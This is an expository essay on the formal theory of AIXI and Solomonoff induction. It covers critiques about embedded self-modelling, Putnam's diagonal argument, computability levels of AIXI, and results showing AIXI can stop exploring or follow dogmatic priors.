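If a reasoner is computable, some program runs it step by step and prints its forecasts, so AIXI can represent it in the simulated sense too. The predictive and simulated senses still differ, because quite different programs can compute the same environment, as with the two readings of Laplace's rule, and perhaps only some of them contain a running copy of the reasoner.

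A copy can also play either of two roles inside a program. The program may use the copy as its forecaster, so that the copy's expectations become the probabilities of the next percept. Or the copy may only be part of the simulated world, like a scientist who walks past the agent's camera. Her beliefs affect AIXI's forecasts only through what the camera would see her do. Xia adds that a sufficiently large computable version of AIXI contains a copy of Rob thinking about that machine. For her argument, the copy must be a forecaster, because a copy that is only part of the simulated world would give AIXI an accurate picture of someone having good ideas but no other benefit from them.

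Bensinger argues in his dialogue that a machine that ran every program and never updated on evidence would also contain a copy of Rob, but would ignore it. To benefit from such a copy, AIXI has to know which program to trust and when, and it decides this entirely by how well programs have predicted percepts. Rob expects that for every program that reasons like a naturalist, there will be simpler ones that fit the past equally well and then predict differently. Bensinger therefore grants that AIXI contains the expert copies, but thinks their prior weight is the problem. Cyan instead expected the naturalistic programs to be shorter, because a program that exempts one lump of matter from the physics that governs everything else needs extra code for the exemption.

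### Physical and indexical hypotheses

Replying to Cyan in the comments, Bensinger specified what he thinks is missing. He says the hypothesis space contains a reasoner R that is a reductionist about R, meaning that R takes its own thinking to consist only of physical processes. But no hypothesis natively represents AIXI as "me", the one doing the hypothesising. In his terms, AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one. An indexical hypothesis is about which thing in the world is oneself. For example, someone who wakes up in one of two identical hospital rooms may have a complete plan of the building and still not know which room they are in.

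The distinction is real, but AIXI can represent more of the indexical side than this suggests. A program that simulates the hospital must also contain code that selects which part of the simulation to output as percepts. So "this building, seen from the third floor" and "this building, seen from the seventh floor" are different programs, and AIXI can give them different credences and update on what it sees when the door opens. In the same thread, the commenter itaibn0 pointed out that any program with appreciable weight must pick out a part of its universe, because the match between that part and AIXI's inputs and actions is the only reason to take the program seriously.

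A similar reply applies to Bensinger's complaint about bridges, the rules that connect experiences to events in the world. He objects that AIXI's one fixed rule identifies its experiences with a program's output, so it can't evaluate whether sensing a "3" is the same thing as a certain string of bits in a simulated machine. But one program can print "3" when those bits appear and another can print it when different bits appear, so AIXI compares the two bridges by comparing the two programs. The complaint still holds for AIXI's internal states, because nothing in the formalism connects its calculations to anything in the simulated world.

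A commenter in the thread called dankane offered a good test case, in which AIXI discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's. AIXI could alter BRAIN slightly, see what changes, and conclude that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger called the scenario reasonable, but objected that BRAIN would remain a tool to AIXI, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. Dankane replied that knowing its outputs will stop mattering once BRAIN breaks already seems to give AIXI enough reason to be careful.

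In both descriptions, AIXI knows where its percepts come from and where its actions enter the world, but it cannot represent that BRAIN's circuits determine the next action. Every member of $\mathcal{M}$ receives $a_t$ from outside, so in each, BRAIN outputs whatever AIXI chooses, and no fact about BRAIN makes one choice more likely than another.

### The wine example

In the Arbital dialogue, Ashley worries that a Solomonoff inductor could not accommodate an ordinary discovery. She drinks wine, her emotions change, and she wonders whether they might be made of something the wine can touch. Perhaps alcohol affects neurons, in which case she is not a separate soul.

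AIXI can make much of this discovery. Suppose its percepts include readings from a sensor pointed at its own hardware, such as the scanner Xia proposes in Bensinger's dialogue, which reports the states of the transistors. Programs that model how alcohol affects circuits will predict the readings after a drink better than programs that don't, and so will gain weight. AIXI can therefore represent the discovery in the predictive sense, and also in the simulated sense, because some program runs a copy of Ashley who drinks and draws her conclusion about neurons.

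The first-person sense requires AIXI to conclude that the wine will affect its own choices. For example, suppose a machine exactly follows AIXI's formula when sober. Each evening it can drink a glass of wine for a reward of 1. It then takes a quiz with two possible answers, earning a reward of 10 for the right one and nothing for the wrong one. The machine knows the right answer, but after wine its circuits pick an answer at random.

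AIXI's formula calculates values as if every later action will be the best one available. The machine therefore values the evening with wine at $1+10=11$ and the evening without at 10, so it drinks. A reasoner that forecasts its own answers values the evening with wine at $1+\tfrac12\cdot10=6$ and stays sober. By drinking, the machine gets 4 fewer points an evening on average.

More evenings don't help, because the machine predicted that the right answer pays 10 and the wrong answer pays 0, and both predictions keep coming true. It has no regret as a predictor. It can have a complete model of the chemistry of alcohol and still plan to answer correctly. The hypothesis that no answer earns the prize after wine would stop it from drinking, though for the wrong reason, but is refuted the first time the random answer happens to be right.

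The problem arises only when the wine changes the machine's choice itself. If the wine instead garbles the answer after the history has recorded the chosen action, the garbling is part of the environment. AIXI can then learn that its commands become unreliable after wine, and it will decline to drink it.

Hutter thinks the problem will not matter in practice, according to a comment by Cole Wyeth under Bensinger's post. An agent builds a model of its hardware from observations such as seeing its own hand holding the pen and reading what it has written. According to Wyeth's summary, one possible exception is the part of the hardware that produces and stores the action bits, which is the part the wine reaches in the quiz.

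### Two identical agents meet

Bensinger's other test is whether an agent can learn about itself from other minds. Someone considering an unfamiliar drug can study its effects on other people and expect similar effects on herself, because she sees herself as one brain among many. Bensinger argues that AIXI can't reason this way. If two physically identical AIXI agents met, neither could fully understand the other, since neither is in its own hypothesis space, and neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's.

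A commenter called matheist was not convinced, and proposed giving the agents mirrors and cameras and letting each read the other's record of observations and rewards through a cable. Eventually, the shortest programs that account for both records might well treat the two machines alike. This seems right for percepts. If a coolant leak turns the twin's camera image purple, a program with one rule for both cameras is shorter than one with a separate rule for each, so AIXI should expect its own image to turn purple after a leak. AIXI can make this inference without the concept "I". Ashley makes the same point about people when she notes that a program that already models humans needs little extra code to model one more.

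Suppose instead that the twin starts giving wrong answers after drinking wine. AIXI can learn this about the twin, but it can't represent the corresponding fact about itself, because its hypotheses contain no predictions of its own answers that it could revise.

The twins can also play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this game between identical copies to distinguish two kinds of agent. An agent that follows classical game theory treats its choice as independent of the other player's and defects. An agent that models itself as part of the world can recognise that its copy will choose as it does, and cooperate.

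AIXI's class includes a very simple environment in which the other player's move always equals AIXI's own, so this case doesn't require a first-person belief. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. After some rounds of cooperation, one agent might suspect that its opponent always cooperates, and defect to get the 5. Its twin runs the same calculation on the same history and defects in the same round. Both get 1, which rules out the hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates but is consistent with the hypothesis that the opponent's move always matches the agent's own. Under the matching hypothesis, cooperation gives 3 and defection gives 1, so both go back to cooperating.

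This illustration uses only two hypotheses and is not a theorem about the full class, but it suggests that AIXI could cooperate with its twin without ever thinking "that is another me". An agent that does think so could cooperate in the first round, before it has seen any of the twin's moves. To do the same, AIXI would need earlier evidence, for instance from watching other pairs of identical robots.

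### What a first-person belief could change

Blaine answers that programs that represent themselves as part of the universe will gain weight if this helps them predict, which is hard to fault for a system that only predicts. A first-person belief that changes no forecast makes no difference to the predictor's record. It would be hard to say what any remaining failure of understanding in the inductor consists of.

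Bensinger argued that a Cartesian agent cannot directly represent a world without itself in it, because all its hypotheses are about its own inputs and what causes them. Cyan replied that this conflates the probabilities of hypotheses with the probabilities of future data, which statisticians keep separate. AIXI predicts only its inputs, but the programs it uses to predict them can model an entire universe, including periods when no agent exists.

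The wine example shows one observable difference for an agent, since the naturalised reasoner stays sober and earns more. An agent's goals can create another. Suppose two programs send AIXI the same percepts whatever it does, but a painting in a locked room survives in one and burns in the other. Both programs compute the same environment, so they count as a single member of $\mathcal{M}$. This doesn't hurt AIXI's performance, because its reward is part of the percept. But an agent meant to protect the painting needs to distinguish the two cases, and it can't do so by predicting percepts alone.

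The commenter jimrandomh took this to be the real lesson of Bensinger's post. He argued that if an agent's goals concern its model of the world rather than a sensory channel, the agent can find itself in that model. Self-modelling is then no longer a problem, he thought, but defining the goals is still hard. Another commenter, Houshalter, doubted that finding itself would be easy for the agent, and could not see how to begin writing a program that locates a copy of itself in a simulated universe.

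### Inner content and outer system

Ashley has another answer to the defence that would hold even if a Solomonoff inductor predicted perfectly. When Blaine tells her in the Arbital dialogue that the mixture includes a copy of her own thinking, she replies that this puts the good reasoning in a program inside the system. Natural selection produced humans, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works, because the intelligence is in the humans and not in the selection process. Similarly, a method that promotes programs with good epistemology need not be good epistemology itself.

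Ashley gives examples of what the outer system might lack. People find it easier to understand others because they can use their own minds as a model. They also build explanations out of parts, so that someone who has learned of a mother will expect a father. Programs in the mixture may do both, but the formalism has no explicit support for either. Ashley claims that a better theory of reasoning might state these principles outright, not that their absence would be a disadvantage to someone with an infinitely fast computer. Blaine agrees that Solomonoff induction may only bootstrap its way to good epistemology, though he maintains that the outer system already contains a lot of it.

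That concession does not affect Xia's claim about performance, but it weakens the claim that naturalised induction would have nothing to contribute. It also matters to anyone who wants to build an approximation, because the designer implements the outer system, and the inner content appears only if the search finds a program that contains it.

Ashley's comparison with natural selection can be extended. AIXI's weights respond only to forecasts of percepts, just as selection favours only traits that affect reproduction. A naturalised reasoner may know how it will answer a quiz after a glass of wine, but this knowledge is a forecast of its own action, which the conversion to an environment discards. Evidence therefore cannot raise a program's weight for having that knowledge.

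## Why AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class

Any naturalised reasoner that someone could build is computable, so AIXI has a hypothesis that matches the reasoner's forecasts. AIXI has no such hypothesis about itself, because its own policy is uncomputable. Bensinger is right about this fact, which he counted against AIXI. The reason comes from Putnam's construction, which produces, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. But Putnam's argument applies to every agent that tries to learn all computable patterns, so it is less clear that critics can use it against AIXI in particular.

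### The diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. In an essay for the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*, Putnam set two requirements for such a definition. It should eventually detect any computable pattern in the data, as he thought human scientists would, and a machine should be able to calculate it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) sets out the proof that no definition meets both requirements.

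The proof uses the construction behind Neth's dilemma. At each step, the construction writes a bit to which the predictor assigns no more probability than to the alternative. This produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits. Cantor took the first bit of the first sequence on the list, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and flipped each one. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

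Laplace's rule of succession makes a good victim, because it is computable and sensible. If the construction writes a 0 whenever the rule gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and a 1 otherwise, the sequence begins like this:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 under Laplace's rule | Next bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
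| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The output alternates forever. A child would notice the pattern, but Laplace's rule only counts ones and zeros.

We could try to repair the predictor by giving half its weight to the hypothesis that the bits alternate, starting with a 1. The repaired predictor initially gives a 1 probability 3/4, so the construction writes 0, which refutes the new hypothesis. The predictor then follows Laplace's rule again, and the sequence continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each further repair produces a new predictor, and the same construction applies to it.

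Putnam wanted a method to learn patterns such as a series of objects that are red at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. A defender of AIXI can't give this reply, because the whole defence depends on covering every program, however odd.

Putnam also thought that the argument does not apply to working scientists. They propose hypotheses over time and use the first one that fits all the data so far. This method finds the right computable pattern if somebody ever proposes it. But Sterkenburg points out that no program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else, so a stream of proposals that covers them all is uncomputable. If we count the source of the proposals as part of the method, the argument applies to the scientists' method just as it does to Carnap's definition.

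Solomonoff's mixture $\xi$ learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, prove this with the same construction. Suppose that $\xi$ were computable and that the program which writes its diagonal sequence were 50 bits long. By construction, each new bit at least halves the probability that $\xi$ gives to the sequence so far, so after 51 bits this probability is at most $2^{-51}$. But by dominance it can never drop below $2^{-50}$, so the program can't exist. Since the program could be written if $\xi$ were computable, $\xi$ is uncomputable.

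A program running the construction on $\xi$ gets stuck the first time the forecast for a 1 is close to 1/2. It has to determine whether the forecast is above 1/2, but it can only approximate the forecast, with no bound on the remaining error. If the estimate is 0.49, the program cannot determine whether further computation will raise it above 1/2.

Putnam's own version of the construction is slightly different and shows the limit of this escape. His sequence consists of zeros until the forecast for another zero rises above 1/2, then a 1, then zeros again, and so on. If a program could approximate the forecasts of $\xi$ from below, it could determine when to write each 1, because once a rising estimate passes 1/2, the true value must also be above 1/2. The sequence would then be computable, and $\xi$ would infinitely often assign a probability below 1/2 to a 1 that comes next, which the convergence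 theorem rules out. So the forecasts of $\xi$ are not lower semicomputable, even though $\xi$ is. Sterkenburg adds that counting every limit-computable method as a possible learner doesn't help, because for each method there is a limit-computable sequence it never learns, and the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Logicians sort uncomputable problems into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. The higher levels involve oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether a given program ever stops.

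| Level | How a program can find the answer | Where the theory's parts belong |
|---|---|---|
| Computable ($\Delta^0_1$) | It gives the answer to any precision and stops | Laplace's rule |
| Lower semicomputable ($\Sigma^0_1$) | Its estimates rise towards the answer, with unknown error | The mixture $\xi$ |
| Limit-computable ($\Delta^0_2$) | Its guesses eventually settle, with no signal that they have | The forecasts of $\xi$, and AIXI to within a margin $\varepsilon$ |
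| $\Delta^0_3$ | Its guesses settle if it can consult a halting oracle | Exact AIXI |
| $\Delta^0_4$ | Its guesses settle if it can consult an oracle about programs that themselves use a halting oracle | AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value and no last step |

The entries for exact AIXI are upper bounds, so it belongs no higher than the level given.

*On the Computability of AIXI* gives two reasons why AIXI is not limit-computable by default. One is that two actions can be equally good. Suppose the left and right levers are both worth exactly 0.7. A program that approximates these values might put left ahead at 0.69 to 0.68, then right ahead at 0.697 to 0.695, and keep switching forever without settling on either.

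To turn this problem into a proof, Leike and Hutter describe an infinite list of environments. In each one, the first action always earns a reward, while the second earns it only if a particular program halts. An agent that knows the mixture of these environments, and prefers the second action when the two are tied, will choose it only if all of the programs halt. To act optimally, the agent must therefore determine whether infinitely many programs all halt, which no limit-computable procedure can do.

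The other reason is Hutter's original definition of long-run value, which counts only the rewards in futures where percepts never stop. To apply it, the agent has to work out which futures go on forever, and this moves the problem up a level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter instead count all the rewards the agent receives, even if the percepts later stop. The difficulty doesn't arise under either definition if the agent plans only up to a fixed last step $m$.

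The abstract of the 2017 paper says without qualification that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the proofs are more specific. Under Hutter's original definition, with no last step and a specially chosen universal machine, no limit-computable procedure can achieve even near-optimal behaviour. Under the other definition, the example about ties concerns an agent that knows its environment, and the hardness result for AIXI itself is too weak to rule out limit-computability. For every universal machine, the proofs show only that AIXI is not computable.

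A limit-computable policy can come within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's expected value. A program can keep improving its estimates of each action's value and change its recommended action only when another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each change raises the true value of the recommended action by at least, say, half the margin. Since values lie between 0 and 1, only finitely many such changes can occur, so the recommendation settles. If the margins also shrink quickly enough from one time step to the next, the total shortfall stays below $\varepsilon$.

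Leike and Hutter require any ideal agent to be limit-computable, because an ordinary machine can't even approach one that isn't. The near-optimal version of AIXI meets this requirement, but as with Solomonoff's forecasts, whoever runs it can't tell when the current guess is final.

### The mixture is in the class, and the policy is not

Although $\xi$ is uncomputable, it is a member of $\mathcal{M}$. It is a sum of terms that a program can approximate from below, and if we add up rising estimates, the total rises too. AIXI therefore gives positive weight to the hypothesis that its environment is $\xi$ itself, and it acts just like an agent that is certain of this hypothesis. (This depends on a detail of the definition. Leike and Hutter note that if an environment were instead a lower semicomputable rule for the next percept alone, the mixture of all such rules would no longer be lower semicomputable.)

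Leike and Hutter use a diagonal argument applied to agents to prove that AIXI's policy, which maximises reward under $\xi$, is uncomputable. If the policy were computable, a program could run an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. If this program is 20 bits long, its weight is about one in a million.

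AIXI follows its own policy and receives only zeros. The environment assigns probability 1 to each of these zeros, so AIXI's credence in it never falls below one in a million. Departing from the policy is therefore always worth at least a millionth of the maximum reward. As AIXI gets better at predicting the results of its own behaviour, the value it expects from continuing to follow the policy falls towards the true value, 0. Eventually it drops below a millionth of the maximum, and departing has the higher expected value. But AIXI's policy is by definition the best available, so the assumption that a program can compute it must be false.

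A program for a member of $\mathcal{M}$, such as $\xi$, only needs to compute lower bounds on probabilities, which it can raise later. AIXI's policy has to pick one action over the others, and while the estimates of two actions' values are still changing, either might overtake the other.

### Worlds with an AIXI in them

Since $\mathcal{M}$ contains environments and a policy is not an environment, "AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class" has to be read as a claim about an environment that contains AIXI, such as a box with a second AIXI inside. The first agent chooses every percept that goes into the box and sees the action that comes out. After any sequence of percepts, an exact hypothesis about this environment gives probability 1 to the action that AIXI's policy prescribes and 0 to all others.

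If this hypothesis were in $\mathcal{M}$, some program would approximate its probabilities from below. We could run that program for every possible action in parallel and wait until the estimate for one action passed 1/2. That action would have to be the prescribed one, so this procedure would compute AIXI's policy, which Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out. The first agent therefore can't have an exact hypothesis about the box, or about a second AIXI in a robot across the room.

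The problem is milder for a lone AIXI, because its environment takes its actions as input and so no hypothesis has to compute those actions. If everything outside its chip is computable, and the chip affects the percepts only through the chosen actions, then the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$, even though the world contains a working AIXI. The true environment may not be in $\mathcal{M}$ if the percepts reveal more about AIXI's reasoning than its actions. Suppose a screen in the laboratory displays, to many decimal places, the probability that the chip has just calculated for the next percept. No program can reproduce these numbers exactly for every history, so $\mathcal{M}$ may not contain an exact hypothesis about the screen.

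AIXI can still hold hypotheses that are accurate for a finite time. The simplest is a table of the second AIXI's actions. If the second AIXI has two possible actions, a table of its first 1,000 actions takes 1,000 bits, plus a little for the program that reads them out. This is no better than a predictor that gives each action probability 1/2, which also loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 steps. A planner would need a larger table, because it has to know what the second AIXI would do after percepts that the second AIXI never receives. With two possible percepts per step, a table that covers every possible percept sequence over the first 20 steps has more than a million entries.

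A program can also approximate the second AIXI's calculation for a fixed number of stages and then output its current guess. Such a program can be very short, because specifying an enormous number such as $10^{100}$ takes few bits. It may predict a great many actions correctly before its first mistake. But it can't match the exact policy after every history, because that policy is incomputable.

AIXI often doesn't need an exact hypothesis. Suppose the second AIXI finds a lever that always gives a reward and pulls it from then on. Its actions then form a very simple sequence, which the first AIXI will learn to predict. The argument about the box excludes a rule for what the second AIXI would do after every possible history, but the first AIXI can predict well without such a rule as long as the actual history is simple.

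*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environments, uses rock-paper-scissors to show why mutual prediction is harder in a contest. If two players could both predict each other better than chance, each would expect to win more often than it loses, and they can't both be right. At least one of them must therefore lack an accurate hypothesis about the other.

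In such a world the regret bound still holds, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. Demski and Garrabrant list what can then go wrong for a Bayesian agent. Its credences may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match the observed frequencies, and it may be badly mistaken about hidden quantities and about what causes what. They add that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume that the true environment is in the class. None of this proves that AIXI would do badly against a copy of itself, but there is no theorem to show that it would do well. (Some later constructions restore the guarantee with oracles that answer at random in the paradoxical cases.)

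### A computable version

One could try to avoid the problem by making AIXI computable. Hutter designed such a version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each of them at most $t$ steps of computation per action. Each program returns a recommended action and an estimate of the reward to expect. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches for proofs that a program's estimates are never too high, and it keeps only the programs for which it finds such a proof. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

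AIXI*tl* runs about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps each, so each action takes on the order of $t\cdot2^l$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t$ at one billion, that is about $10^{39}$ steps, which would take a machine running $10^{18}$ steps per second about 40 trillion years. With $l=1{,}000$, $2^l$ alone exceeds $10^{300}$.

AIXI*tl* is also outside its own hypothesis class, in its case because of its running time. Its program can be short, since it consists of a general search procedure and the numbers $l$ and $t$. But it needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per action, and its candidates are limited to $t$, so no candidate can run a full copy of AIXI*tl* to see what it would do. A candidate might still model parts of the machine, such as its power supply or camera. A version with a limit of $t\cdot2^l$ steps or slightly more could simulate the original, though not itself. AIXI can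 simulate all of these versions, since each is a program.

A cleverer design would not close this gap completely, because of the diagonal argument. If a predictor takes $T$ steps to forecast each bit, the program that contradicts it takes $T$ steps plus the few it needs to compare the forecast with 1/2 and write the bit. So a predictor that learns every pattern a program can produce at $t$ steps per bit must itself take roughly $t$ steps per bit or more. The factor of $2^l$ comes from exhaustive search, and the diagonal argument does not rule out a far more efficient agent that is only slightly too slow to be in its own class.

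### What computable agents can know about themselves

A critic might still say that an ordinary program has an advantage over AIXI, because it can contain a complete description of itself. This is true, and the technique is an old one. Consider the instruction

> Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

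Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, a programmer can use the same trick to give any program access to its own full text, which the program can inspect or run.

But giving a program its own text doesn't guarantee that it can predict its own output. Suppose a forecaster $F$ is a program that reads the text of any other program and always answers, in finite time, whether that program will print "left" or "right". Now write a program $C$ that obtains its own text, runs $F$ on it, and prints the opposite of the answer, so that $F$ is wrong about $C$. If $F$ instead ran $C$ to see what it prints, $C$ would run $F$, which would run $C$ again, and neither would ever finish. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same endless loop between two agents that each try to simulate the other.

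The result shows only that no shortcut can predict every program. Many programs are easy to predict. A thermostat, for example, follows a rule that anyone can apply in their head. In general, though, the way to find out what a computable agent will do is to run it.

AIXI can hold a description of itself, just as an ordinary program can. Its definition fits on one line, and some programs in its class simulate environments that contain Hutter's book, where that definition appears. Neither AIXI nor a computable agent can always predict its own next action. However, some program could compute a computable agent's future actions given enough time, while no program in AIXI's class can do this for AIXI, however long it runs.

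An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously to the critics thought that the difference didn't matter. The specialist said that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but neither can humans, and probably no agent can. People can still understand how their observations depend on what they have seen and done so far, and the specialist said that AIXI does the same. The specialist admitted to having no formal version of this claim. The forecaster example provides part of one by showing that an agent can have its whole text and still have no general way to predict its own output.

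The reply answers the argument from uncomputability taken alone. Bensinger's agent needs to know that its chip fails when it gets too hot, and a rough model of the chip is enough for that. If lacking an exact self-model disqualified an agent, it would disqualify every naturalised reasoner that anyone could build. But the reply doesn't answer the wine example. The machine in that example drank because its hypotheses contained no forecasts of its own answers, not even rough ones, and the same would be true if it were computable.

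Demski and Garrabrant draw a different lesson from the comparison. Their concern is that AIXI is a theory of agents much larger than the environments they learn about. A physical agent is part of its world and therefore smaller than it, and a perfect model of the world would have to include a perfect model of the agent. As they put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They don't object that AIXI is impossible to run, and they compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies an impractical model to understand practical ones. They also aren't especially worried that the real world might be uncomputable.

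A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out only a few of the consequences, and those only roughly. AIXI has the opposite problem when it meets another AIXI, since it knows everything its hypotheses predict but doesn't have the right hypothesis among them. The standard theory of Bayesian learning assumes that an agent knows what each of its hypotheses predicts, because it needs those predictions to update its credences when a percept arrives. AIXI satisfies this assumption by being uncomputable, but a physical agent can't satisfy it and so needs a different account of how to learn.

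## Why matching every predictor is not matching every agent

Xia claims that AIXI always wins against programs, but the regret bound behind this claim covers only prediction. AIXI can forecast nearly as well as any computable reasoner without earning nearly as much reward as any computable agent. This is because an agent's actions, unlike a predictor's forecasts, affect which data it sees, and one action can determine how much reward is available from then on.

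### Learning only from the actions taken

Let $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after history $h$. This is the expected future reward from following $\pi$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI's own estimate of this value is $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. For every $\mu$ in the class, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that

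$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\;\to\;0$$

with probability one as the history grows, provided that the agent is following $\pi$. The proof relies on strong merging, because two forecasters who agree about all future events must also agree about the expected reward.

This is called on-policy convergence because it covers only the policy that the agent follows. If AIXI wrongly believes that the lever it never pulls is the worse one, and doesn't expect the information from a pull to make up for the lost reward, the mistake can last forever.

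Hutter knew of this difficulty early on. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that AIXI's choices converge to the best ones only if its forecasts also converge for the actions it doesn't take, and that those forecasts may not converge in some relevant environments. The paper still claims that AIXI can asymptotically learn every problem "of relevance", but leaves open whether strange exceptions exist.

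### AIXI stops exploring too soon

An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, the value of its policy approaches the value of the best policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish a strong version, which requires the gap between the two values to approach zero, from a weak version, which requires this only of the average gap over time. Under the weak version, the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

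Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in a region with no reward and no exit counts as optimal because no policy could do better there. Even so, AIXI meets neither version. Hutter conjectured that it meets the weak one, but Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it can fail to, and extended the result to every fixed prior.

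The proof can be illustrated with a robot that has two actions. If it stays, it receives a reward of 1/2 per step. If it explores, it leaves on an excursion and receives no reward until it returns. Later excursions take longer, so the robot's value is at most $1/t$ if it starts an excursion at step $t$.

Suppose AIXI controls the robot and keeps going on excursions forever. By on-policy convergence, the value it expects at the start of an excursion must fall towards zero. But AIXI's credence in the true environment never drops below its starting weight, because that environment predicts every percept with certainty. If this weight is one in a thousand, AIXI can always expect at least 0.0005 from staying put. The value it expects from an excursion eventually falls below that, so AIXI must stop exploring.

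Consider a second environment that is identical to the first until AIXI's last exploration ends, but in which the exploring action then gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has seen the same history in both environments, so it never explores again in either. In the second, it receives 1/2 at every step when it could receive 1, even though it predicts its own rewards perfectly. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and never learns that the alternative has improved.

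*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to a bad prior. Orseau's stronger result is that no prior over all computable environments prevents this failure.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

In Orseau's example AIXI may explore for a while before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a version of AIXI that may never explore at all. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, such as that of a robot that never leaves its chair. Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives percepts the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. A program can compute $\pi$, compare it with the agent's actions, and approximate $\xi$ from below, so $\nu$ is in $\mathcal{M}$. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, define a new mixture:

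$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This mixture still gives positive weight to every member of $\mathcal{M}$, so it is as universal as the original. Using this mixture amounts to choosing a universal machine on which $\nu$ has a very short program. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic.

While the robot stays in its chair, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so no evidence can change their relative credence. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot's credence in $\nu$ stays at $1/1.01$, or about 99%. Leaving the chair has a value of 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $0.01/1.01\approx0.0099$. If staying has a value of 0.02, the robot stays, even if the next room would give a reward of 1 at every step. In general, by the theorem, AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from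 doing so.

The same change hardly affects a predictor. Since $\xi'$ gives every string at least 0.005 times the probability that $\xi$ gives it, the total log loss of $\xi'$ exceeds that of $\xi$ by at most $\log_2 200\approx7.6$ bits on any data. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's rewards are not similarly protected against a change of universal machine, because for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy earns in every environment.

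Suppose a contest pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit, and a policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will follow it and earn an average of 1/3 per step, less than it would earn by tossing a coin. If its percepts show the correct bit after each guess, it can learn to predict the bits very well and still submit wrong answers, because it believes that deviating from the policy would put its future reward at risk. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, since it risks nothing by changing an answer it already expects to be wrong.

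AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, has the additional weakness that it follows a program only if it can prove that the program's reward estimates are never too high. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a universal machine that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would report an impossibly high estimate if it found one. To verify any program on this machine, AIXI*tl* would have to prove that the search never succeeds. A consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* has no verified programs to follow.

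All these machines look contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic one unnatural. Requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program might exclude it, but the choice of standard machine would still be arbitrary. The requirement may also fail to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies such as "do nothing", because a simple policy adds few bits to the translation program.

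### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Before these results, one of the main arguments for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent and reports a proof that AIXI satisfies it.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. To improve on a policy $\pi$, a rival policy would have to choose a different action after some history that both can reach. But some environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and reward 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it isn't an improvement across the whole class. The environment's program only has to store one finite history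 and one action, so the environment is computable even when $\pi$ is not.

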